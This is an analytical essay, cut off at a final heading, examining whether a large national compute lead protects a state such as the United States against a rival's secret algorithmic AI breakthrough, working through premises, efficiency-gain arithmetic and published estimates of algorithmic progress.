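# Compute superiority as a hedge against a rival's unobserved algorithmic breakthrough

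## The argument and what it assumes

AI systems improve mainly when their developers apply more computing power or find better methods. Computing power is hard to hide because it requires chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, but a better method may fit in a few pages of notes. A government that competes with another in AI therefore has reason to worry that a laboratory in the rival state will find a much better way to train AI models and keep it secret, without any intelligence service noticing.

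One reply is that a large lead in computing power works as a hedge. Suppose the United States has several times as much computing power as China, and the breakthrough happens in China. Eventually the method leaks, someone publishes it, or an American laboratory discovers it independently. American firms then run it on their larger stock of chips, and the United States regains the lead. If that is right, missing a discovery is less dangerous for a state with more computing power than for one with less.

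In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best one OpenAI then sold, at about four percent of the price. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* (2025), although Chinese media had run glowing profiles of the company since 2023. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, blame too little contact between officials and researchers, since publications and patents had shown what Chinese laboratories were doing. It is doubtful that AI fits their further claim that open research makes the emergence of a new technology less likely to surprise anyone today. AI developers increasingly leave their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, as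 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes, and DeepSeek surprised Washington although it did publish its insights. In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had drawn closer to the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected.

### Compute, training and better methods

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, defines compute, or computing power, as the chips, data centers and electricity that a laboratory runs. Training uses the chips to adjust a model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Research needs compute too. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), compare an AI developer to a chemist who tries many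 mixtures and throws away the failures before settling on a formula. A state with ten times its rival's compute (a compute lead of R = 10) can train bigger models, run more copies of them or test more ideas, but Gan stresses that these activities draw on the same chips.

An algorithmic improvement lets a developer get more out of the same compute. The best-known example is the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model, which displaced an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports an experiment in which the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same performance in a small training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times as much. This factor is the efficiency gain, g, and a developer's effective compute is g times the compute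 it has. With g = 3, a laboratory with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 3,000.

This arithmetic does not apply to improvements that produce an ability no amount of compute produced before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes algorithmic secrets that may allow a powerful model to be trained with fewer resources from those that may unlock something new. In the second case g has no finite value, because no number of chips running the old method can match the new ability.

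Methods also improve steadily through advances that nobody calls breakthroughs. According to Lin and Heim's RAND commentary, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimates collected in an Epoch AI post run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its author guesses ten, with a range of 2 to 50. A rival that secretly holds a threefold gain is therefore about six months of ordinary progress ahead on that guess, and thirteen on Lin and Heim's figure. That is a real advantage, but other laboratories will make much the same gain by their own methods. A thirtyfold gain would take them much longer to match.

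### The five premises

Set out in full, the hedge argument needs five things to be true.

1. The state has a large lead in compute, and can use it.
2. The new method rewards compute: a developer who applies more gets more out of it.
3. Knowledge of the method spreads beyond the laboratory that found it.
4. The state can reproduce the method from whatever knowledge reaches it.
5. The rival gains nothing lasting before the state has caught up.

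If all five assumptions hold, the rival's secret breakthrough gives it a temporary advantage. When that advantage ends, the state regains its old lead, so neither the breakthrough nor the state's failure to notice it matters in the long run.

Each premise is open to question. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that the United States will have seven to twelve times China's compute in 2027, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its export controls. The United States may also be unable to use its full lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) gives the United States five times China's compute, but its scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028. This is because many companies share the American chips, while China could gather most of its own into one national project.

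The Transformer is a favorable example for the second premise because its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that innovations like it benefit the compute-rich more than the compute-poor. The next innovation may not scale this way. If a method works as well on a small cluster as on a large one, a compute lead gives no advantage in using it.

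People who model AI progress often take the third premise for granted. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of how small models catch up with large ones, assumes that gains in efficiency reach every developer at once. It acknowledges that this is a simplification and that a company might keep an innovation to itself. The fourth premise is easily confused with the third, but it is separate, because many people can know roughly what a laboratory did without being able to make it work.

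It is hard to judge whether an algorithmic gain would last if AI speeds up AI research. Rhodium Group describes an unsettled dispute over whether models that can build their successors without human help would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. A head start of a few months may be all the rival needs in the first case, but it would not last in the second.

If each of the five premises held with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, all five would hold with probability 0.33. They are not independent, because a method simple enough to explain in an hour is easy to leak and fairly easy to rebuild, and the sooner both happen, the less time the rival has to benefit. Still, the conclusion that a rival's secret breakthroughs *do not matter* requires all five premises to hold for every breakthrough worth worrying about.

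The conclusion that a rival's secret breakthroughs *matter less* requires much weaker assumptions. It is only that a state facing such a breakthrough is better off with a compute lead than without one. An even chance that the method spreads within a year is enough to give the lead some value, and the conclusion can hold even if the method never spreads.

### A margin, and a means of recovery

Suppose a state has ten units of compute, a rival has one, and both start with equally good methods. If the rival secretly finds a method with g = 3, its effective compute rises to three, while the state still has ten. Here the lead serves as a margin that outweighs the rival's gain whenever R is larger than g, even if the method never leaks and the state never replicates it.

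Now suppose g is 30. The rival's effective compute is 30 against the state's 10, so the state's lead has failed as a margin. If the state later learns the method and gets the same gain from it, its effective compute rises to 300 against the rival's 30, which restores the original ratio of ten to one. In this case the lead serves as a means of recovery, and the argument depends on every premise from the second to the fifth.

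Writers on the subject do not consistently separate the two senses, which depend on different facts. The margin depends on how R compares with g, while the recovery depends on how quickly the state copies the method and what the rival does in the meantime. If a breakthrough gives the rival a wholly new ability, the margin fails at any R because extra chips cannot make up for a method the state lacks, but the state may still be able to recover.

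Even when a compute lead does not settle the outcome, it can give the leader more time to respond. In Gan's scenario, two countries agree to pause, but the weaker one, six months behind, secretly continues. It would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier with its smaller stock of compute, or 4.4 months with as much compute as the leader. Gan's inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured most of them, but one would expect either side to have less time to respond to a secret advance when the two are closer in compute.

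### Who argues what

The most noticed version of the argument came after R1. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), held that DeepSeek's techniques could benefit American firms more than Chinese ones, because the Americans could apply them to much larger computing resources and so deliver better AI to more customers. His support for the premises is uneven. He had strong evidence that the techniques would spread and could be replicated, since DeepSeek had described nearly all its innovations in detail, researchers at American universities had reproduced some of the results, and American firms were already adapting the techniques. For the compute lead, he relied on a forecast that Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC would be stuck for years with older chip-making technology. For the premise that better methods reward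 more compute, he quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who says that companies put their efficiency savings entirely into training smarter models. That is evidence of what companies do with their savings, but it leaves open the technical question of whether a given method keeps improving results at larger scale.

Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher then at RAND, made a similar case in *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* (Just Security, 2025). He argued that efficiency gains make compute more important, because companies with vast clusters can use the same gains to go beyond current limits. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* (January 2025), written within days of R1's release, he and Sihao Huang distinguished an "access effect" for smaller developers from a "performance effect" for larger ones.

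He went further in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but thought this parity was less important than it looked. He proposed thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, so that a country with roughly ten times the compute can run ten times as many. This margin argument about running models holds as long as a virtual employee requires about the same compute in both countries. A secret method that let China run its models on a tenth of the chips would cancel the advantage until American firms had the method too.

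Two other sources come closer to a general argument for the hedge that does not depend on DeepSeek's openness. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds that "Algorithmic secrets are leaky". It argues that companies in both countries learn each other's methods by talking to a rival's model, reading what it publishes, hiring its researchers and stealing, so no large gap in algorithms can last and compute decides the race. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes the same view in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* (2026). He expects algorithms and data to even out between the United States and China over the medium term, leaving each nation's gains from AI to depend on its compute.

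Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees with much of the argument, although he looks like its natural opponent. In his essay series Situational Awareness (2024), he argued that algorithmic secrets could easily be worth as much to American laboratories as having 10 to 100 times more compute, if they defend them, and that failing to defend them was probably the likeliest way for China to stay in the race. He agrees that secrets leak, and in 2024 thought American laboratories were leaking almost everything. He also agrees that whoever gets hold of a method can use it. He says more compute will not help current models past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful training data, but he expects new methods to open the way to further scaling. His view is therefore compatible with the premise that the methods themselves reward compute.

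Aschenbrenner disagrees with premise 3. He doesn't think leakiness has to be permanent, because the secrets "are defensible". Perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know how a breakthrough really works, and a company can vet and monitor that many. He points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that secrecy strict enough to work would slow research and drive researchers out. Aschenbrenner accepts some slowdown, but thinks it is better to keep the secrets and 90 percent of the speed than to keep all the speed and lose the whole advantage.

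He also rejects premise 5. In response to the claim that the United States would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, he argues that a lead of one or two months, unlike a lead of one or two years, leaves no room to make very powerful systems safe. He is not confident that premise 1 holds in the long run, because he thinks China may be able to build data centers faster than the United States.

Aschenbrenner was writing about Chinese spies stealing American secrets, but his numbers weaken the case for the hedge if China holds the secret. If a well-kept secret is worth 10 to 100 times the compute, a Chinese secret of that size would cancel or outweigh a tenfold American compute lead. If secrets can be defended, a Chinese laboratory can defend its own, and the United States could take a long time to recover. Aschenbrenner does not draw this conclusion, and he expected American laboratories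 to be years ahead, but it follows from what he says.

### From published advances to secret ones

Allen and Heim were writing about DeepSeek, which had published its methods and models online and so supplied the knowledge that premises 3 and 4 require. Applying their conclusion to a breakthrough that a rival conceals is a further step, which neither of them took in these pieces, and it removes their best evidence.

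Allen notes that American firms had already found some of DeepSeek's techniques on their own and kept quiet about them. Lin and Heim allow for this possibility when they say that American companies can exploit DeepSeek's discoveries "assuming they haven't already made similar breakthroughs" in private. The American firms' experience supports the case for the hedge because it shows that laboratories do find the same methods independently. It also shows that a laboratory can use a good method for some time without outsiders knowing.

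Allen also notes that DeepSeek had replicated methods American companies never published, and considers the evidence fairly strong that it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. So a company can copy methods without published papers. But DeepSeek could query a rival's public product and learn from its answers. A laboratory that used its breakthrough only for internal work, or only for its government, would not give rivals that access.

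The formal models are not much help here either. In Gan's equations, knowledge flows from the leading country to the follower and stops flowing once the follower overtakes. The hedge needs knowledge to flow the other way, from a compute-poor country that has jumped ahead to a compute-rich one that has not noticed. No other premise covers the further problem that the compute-rich country cannot estimate g while it is unaware of the breakthrough. It therefore cannot tell whether its lead is still large enough to serve as a margin or whether it should already be trying to recover.

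## How a copied efficiency gain preserves a compute lead

The claim that copying a rival's method restores the old lead comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which models what happens when one improvement reaches developers with very different budgets. The AAAI conference on AI published the paper in 2025. Heim applied the paper's access and performance effects to DeepSeek.

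### One improvement, two effects

In the model a developer invests *i* dollars in compute. The price of hardware determines how many arithmetic operations the money buys, and the quality of the developer's algorithms determines the performance, *p*, that those operations produce. Together these give

p = f(i)

where f rises with investment. For any given investment it also rises over time, because chips get cheaper and methods get better. By performance Pilz and colleagues mean something measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text it has not seen. They use "capability" for the practical tasks a model can do, such as solving coding problems, which may appear abruptly as performance climbs.

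A rise in f lowers the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, which is the access effect. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. A rise in f also increases the performance a developer can get from a given investment, which is the performance effect. A company with $1,000 to spend could train a better classifier in 2021 than in 2017. So a discovery that lets small developers reach the previous frontier also lets large developers go beyond it.

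Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can afford the performance that some capability X requires. The large investor reaches X after one round of improvements, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor is well past X. All three get the same performance for the same spending, so the price of X falls for all of them and comes within the largest budget first.

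The model has three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, developers can use only the models they train themselves, and efficiency gains reach everyone equally. The hedge depends most on equal access to efficiency gains. If a small investor is more efficient than a large one (has a better f), the small investor can be ahead in the model.

Pilz and colleagues do relax the assumption of equal access, but mainly to consider secrets held by the leaders. Large investors can hire the best researchers and have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Advances therefore spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies. This secrecy widens the lead of whoever has the most compute. A secret held by a rival with less compute narrows or reverses that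 lead, and the equal-access result applies again only once the secret has spread.

The model shows who is ahead but not by how much, because Pilz and colleagues drew their curves as illustrations and make no claim about how steep they are.

### Before and after copying

If the method multiplies every user's effective compute by the same factor, g, the state's lead in effective compute is R/g before it copies the method. Afterwards both sides have multiplied their effective compute by g, so the lead is R again.

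If the state has R = 10 times the rival's compute and the rival secretly becomes g = 5 times more efficient, each unit of the rival's compute is equivalent to five of the state's. The state's lead shrinks from 10 to 1 to 2 to 1. Once the state copies the gain, it has 50 effective units to the rival's 5, which restores the 10 to 1 lead.

| Secret gain (g), with R = 10 | Before the state copies | After the state copies |
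|---|---|---|
| 2 | State leads 5 to 1 | State leads 10 to 1 |
| 5 | State leads 2 to 1 | State leads 10 to 1 |
| 10 | Level | State leads 10 to 1 |
| 30 | Rival leads 3 to 1 | State leads 10 to 1 |
| 100 | Rival leads 10 to 1 | State leads 10 to 1 |

The gain that cancels the lead is g = R, which is where the lead stops serving as a margin.

A state with a large compute lead can match a rival's breakthrough even with a poor copy of it. Suppose the state has ten units of compute to the rival's one, and the rival's method gives a thirtyfold gain. A copy that gives only a threefold gain raises the state's ten units to 30, level with the rival, and a copy that gives a fifteenfold gain puts the state ahead by 5 to 1. In general, the state needs a gain of only g/R to draw level, where g is the rival's gain and R is the ratio of the state's compute to the rival's. A larger compute lead therefore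 makes the premise about replication easier to satisfy. With R = 2, the state would need a fifteenfold gain to match the rival's thirtyfold one.

Whether g is likely to exceed R depends on how large single improvements tend to be. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every frontier company regularly finds improvements equivalent to multiplying its compute by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and once in a while by 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute over earlier designs (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7), and that the better balance between model size and training data worked out in 2022 was equivalent to a two- to fourfold increase. Epoch AI's collection of estimates includes a roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models on some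 science and mathematics tests, and gains of 5 to 30 times from individual techniques applied after a model's main training run.

A tenfold compute lead would have outweighed most known algorithmic improvements, but a few of the most important would have cancelled or nearly cancelled it. A fivefold lead would probably not have outweighed the Transformer. A rival could also catch up through several smaller secret gains. Three doublings and one gain of 1.2 multiply to 9.6, which nearly cancels a tenfold lead. If the state with that lead also has secret methods worth a factor of two that the rival lacks, the rival needs a gain of 20 to match it.

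### What a lead is worth in years

Another way to judge how large a breakthrough must be is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. If methods improve by a factor of s each year, a gain of R takes T years, where s^T = R. Hence

T = ln R / ln s

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the often-quoted rate (s = 3), a compute lead of R = 6 is worth about 1.6 years, R = 10 about 2.1 years, and R = 18 about 2.6 years. A country with a tenth of the compute and no growth in its stock of chips could therefore train today's best model about two years from now. A secret breakthrough that delivered those two years of progress at once would cancel the tenfold lead. Because the relation is logarithmic, tripling the lead from 6 to 18 adds exactly one year.

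The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who gathered more than 200 language model results on standard text benchmarks from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's error falls with its size and training data, and allowed the effective value of both to grow with the calendar year. In their preferred version, the compute required for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, a tenfold compute lead equals about fifteen months to four years of algorithmic progress.

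The interval leaves out several sources of uncertainty in the estimate by Anson Ho and his co-authors. Their trend implies that methods improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They could not separate better algorithms from better data, and they measured only the main training run. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho accepts a further criticism. The estimate assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment, and without that assumption the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower or substantially faster. With updated data, the interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. A tenfold compute lead would equal nearly six years of algorithmic progress at the bottom of that range and under seven months at the top.

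Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks directly for later models that match an earlier one's estimated capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's list gives about ten times a year for that check and six for the study's main statistical method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on a public index of model ability, and tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each level of ability. The rate in the title depends on weights that the author assigned to the levels by judgment. Ho's best guess of ten lies between these figures.

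| Compute lead (R) | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 10 times a year | Years at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

If the faster estimates of algorithmic progress are right, the same compute lead offsets fewer months of a rival's unshared progress. The rival still needs an efficiency gain g equal to the compute ratio R to catch up, but keeping a year's worth of ordinary progress to itself would give it a tenfold gain instead of a threefold one, enough to cancel a tenfold compute lead.

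All these figures depend on the assumption that progress comes with time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of the comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM, casts doubt on this. It estimates by extrapolation that two innovations that work better at larger scale, the Transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data, account for 88 percent of the gains from 2017 to 2023, measured in logarithms. The compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, so much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may have been developers using a few old ones at larger scale. If so, a country whose compute did not grow could not reach today's frontier just by waiting two years, and the lead would be worth more than the formula implies. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the conclusion extends them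 to 10^23.

### Whether the leader uses the gain

The arithmetic also assumes that the state runs the copied method on all its chips, but its companies might use fewer chips and keep the savings. If a thirtyfold gain led American firms to cut their compute to a tenth while Chinese firms kept theirs unchanged, a tenfold lead would disappear even though both sides had the method. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent after DeepSeek released R1, which suggests that many investors expected efficiency to reduce demand for chips.

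Amodei called that fall baffling. He expected companies to put their savings into smarter models because more intelligent models are worth so much. A method that doubles efficiency lets a company get the same result for $5 million instead of $10 million, or a better result for the original $10 million. He expected both American and Chinese laboratories to use DeepSeek's innovations in training runs costing billions of dollars.

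If he is right, how much each side benefits depends on how many chips it has, and the compute lead survives the spread of the method. He concluded that better efficiency strengthens the case for export controls on chips. He has an interest in the matter because he heads a company that competes with DeepSeek, but the claim can be checked against what companies have done.

Spending has risen as he predicted. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These figures rule out a general retreat from compute, but they don't show how much efficiency gains contributed to the increase, since the companies also need chips to serve more customers.

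Individual models do not always follow the pattern. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, applied to a smaller model. The wider history of computing is mixed too. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites an estimate that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, then stopped rising.

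Amodei also points out that every developer starts by spending little on a wholly new kind of training, which weakens the hedge. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to reason by trial and error. In early 2025, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough to bring huge gains, so several companies could build good reasoning models at once. He expected this "crossover point" to pass as everyone scaled up. Until it does, a tenfold lead in chips gives little advantage in the new method, because nobody is using enough chips for the difference to matter. A state that copies a breakthrough therefore recovers its lead only as fast as it can expand the new kind of training.

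### A constant ratio and a changing gap

Even if the compute ratio returns to ten to one, the gap between the two countries' models need not return to what it was. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. A state that spends $100 million then leads a rival that spends $10 million by 60 to 40. If both become a hundred times more efficient, the state leads by 100 to 80. If both become a thousand times more efficient, both score 100, and the state has lost its advantage on these tasks even though the ratio of effective compute is still ten to one.

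Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving almost no room for extra compute to improve them. Where there is no ceiling, diminishing returns can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's error rate falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that the rival's error rate is 10 percent and the state's is 8 percent. If both increase their effective compute a thousandfold, the rates fall to 5.1 and 4.1 percent, and the gap halves from two percentage points to one.

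A smaller gap can still matter a lot. If a task tolerates an error rate of at most 5 percent, the state in this example can now do it and the rival cannot. Pilz and colleagues expect small advantages to bring outsized rewards where one party can gain only by beating another, as in high-speed trading. Military uses seem to fit that description. A government can therefore infer from the constant ratio that it will probably reach the next threshold first, but not how much that will be worth.

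The record since 2023 is roughly consistent with a steady compute ratio and a steady lag. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts US compute at about seven times China's and the US lead at six to nine months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and both countries' training compute grows by a factor of 4.1, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and a sevenfold lead is worth about nine months. If the follower's compute stayed fixed, the same lead would be worth 1.8 years.

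The match is encouraging, but other explanations fit the short lag equally well. Many companies share the American chips, so any one laboratory's lead over its Chinese counterpart is smaller than the national lead. Efficiency gains also may not reach both sides equally. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, although analysts did not think this was the whole explanation. This practice, called distillation, mostly helps whoever is behind. Epoch AI guesses that it could save a follower several times its compute across a broad range of abilities. If it tripled the effective compute of Chinese laboratories and did nothing for American ones, a sevenfold lead would shrink to a little over twofold, and a much smaller secret breakthrough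 would cancel it.

The value of a compute lead also depends on how a state uses it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research only about 1.9 times faster, because researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among more machines. The American advantage in the number of virtual employees, which Heim stressed, does not shrink in this way. A secret Chinese method that only reduced the compute needed for training would leave that advantage intact, though China's virtual employees might become more capable.

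## Breakthroughs that gain little from extra compute

The calculations so far assume that a new method gives all developers the same gain, whether they train on a thousand chips or a million. In practice, the gain can depend on compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares each new method with the one it replaced, at both a modest and a higher level of compute. It calls a method compute-independent if the gain is similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if the method helps little or does harm at the modest level but helps a great deal at the higher one.

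The hedge works against both compute-independent and compute-dependent methods. Copying a compute-independent method restores the old ratio, while copying a compute-dependent one widens it, because the method gives a larger gain to whoever has more chips. The hedge works less well against methods whose gain shrinks as compute grows, or whose results stop improving beyond some modest scale.

### Testing methods at two sizes

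Sanderson and colleagues trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added one method at a time. Based on earlier papers, they had classed three methods as compute-independent. Layer normalization keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, rotary position embeddings help a model keep track of word order, and FlashAttention rearranges calculations to suit the memory of a GPU, the usual AI chip. They had classed two others as compute-dependent. Both change attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each word with the words before it. Sparse attention skips many of the comparisons, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored data among them.

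Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given accuracy divided by the number needed with the new method, so a figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
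| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two attention methods went from harmful to roughly neutral. This fits only half of the definition of compute-dependence, because neither method showed the large gain that is supposed to follow. The gains reported for the bigger model may be too low, because both methods finished with a lower error than the plain model, which should give a gain above 1 under the paper's own formula.

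The other three methods fit the classification less well, because their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that pattern continued, copying them would restore only part of the state's lead. If g_r is the gain at the rival's scale and g_s is the gain at the state's larger scale, the state's lead after copying is R × g_s / g_r. With R = 10 and the combined gains in the table, the lead is 2.9 to 1 before copying and 5.2 to 1 afterwards.

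Two model sizes so close together are weak evidence of a trend, and the runs were short. The larger model would have needed about 600,000 steps to finish training. The experiment also left out the methods with the largest estimated gains, the Transformer (20- to 50-fold) and mixture-of-experts (7- to 11-fold), which sends each word through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. The team took these estimates from published results. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author, estimates that perhaps 99 percent of all past gains came from compute-dependent methods.

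### How far past gains depended on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examined the same question at a dozen or more sizes, all smaller than Sanderson's, and tuned each design separately. Developers' changes to the Transformer since 2017 gave nearly the same gain at every size. The label "compute-independent" fits these changes well, and the shrinkage in Sanderson's test may come from its short runs. The gains were also modest, totaling less than tenfold.

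By contrast, the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer kept rising with scale. The paper extrapolates it to 352-fold for 2023's large models, at about 10^22 operations. The fitted curves also imply that the Transformer made a compute lead more valuable, because ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of a model's avoidable prediction error with the Transformer, compared with about 14 percent with the LSTM.

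The extrapolation is sensitive to the difference between the two slopes. The paper estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, but if that difference were a quarter smaller or larger, the estimate would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain across that range.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this pattern, in which better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. If AI worked this way, a rival with one unit of compute could discover a method suited to ten units and gain nothing from it until it built more data centers. A state that already had ten units could use the method in full as soon as it copied the rival's discovery.

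There is less evidence about other parts of training. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that two other papers found that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale, whereas *On the Origin* counts it as a constant twofold. Reinforcement learning seems to plateau at a lower level on small models than on large ones, but nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute. Some methods help less as compute grows. Filtering out poor training data helps at small scale, but one study that Forethought cites found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

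Methods whose advantage shrinks with scale are probably common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers drop those methods, so a history of famous methods overrepresents the ones that benefit from more compute. A laboratory with few chips has less reason to drop a method that works only at its own scale, and its secret breakthrough could be such a method.

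### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a compute lead buys less and less even with today's methods. All three, who work at MIT, are also authors of *On the Origin*. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leading one who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, depends on its training compute C:

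loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the figure below 1.7. Each year, both developers get 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and their methods become 2.8 times more efficient.

Under the paper's formula, the leading developer's advantage peaks after 3.3 years, when its loss is 0.20 lower than the meek developer's. After ten years, the leading developer spends about $340 million and the meek developer spends $1,000, but the advantage has shrunk to 0.09. By then both losses are so close to the floor that neither can fall much further.

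If a tenfold lead in chips barely improves a model, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency barely improves it either. Diminishing returns to compute therefore make a state's compute lead less valuable, but they also leave it with less to fear from a rival's secret breakthrough that only saves compute.

The argument also assumes that better methods help the small developer as much as the large one, and later work has weakened this assumption. *On the Origin* suggests that at 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a decade. Suppose the small developer's methods improve 1.5-fold a year while the large developer's still improve 2.8-fold. The gap then peaks at 0.37 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.25 after ten years. It eventually shrinks, but the large developer has a much larger advantage for much longer.

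Another assumption is that loss measures what matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by the same three researchers and two colleagues, finds that the gap in loss shrinks but the leader's advantage on other measures grows forever. Both happen in the earlier example. While the gap between the two error rates halved, the rival's model went from 10 steps between errors to 19.5 and the state's from 12.5 to 24.4, so the gap in steps doubled. For long tasks in which one mistake spoils the result, the number of steps between errors seems the better guide.

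Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure that their model, which describes learning from a fixed body of human text, applies to AI systems that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate. They add that small differences can decide contests between opponents, as in a footrace. In their market data, models that were cheap to run had come very close to the best ones on a standard test. The data on models that were cheap to train were inconclusive, and their gap to the best models looked constant or even growing.

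### A method that stops improving

Suppose a rival's method produces as good a model on the rival's own modest stock of chips as it would on ten times as many. Once the state copies the method, both countries have equally good models, and the state's extra chips help only in running them.

Before the state copies the new method, its compute lead may still protect it, depending on how high the method's ceiling is. If the state's old method, run on ten times the compute, produces a better model than the rival's, the breakthrough gives the rival no meaningful advantage. If the new method's ceiling is higher than anything the old method can reach with the state's chips, the rival is ahead until the state learns the new method, after which the two are level.

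A method that gains little from extra compute is hard to recognize early, because new kinds of training often start small. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models still used little compute in early 2025 and might have looked like such a method, but it did benefit from more compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through later-stage training and more compute for reinforcement learning.

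### A method built for different chips

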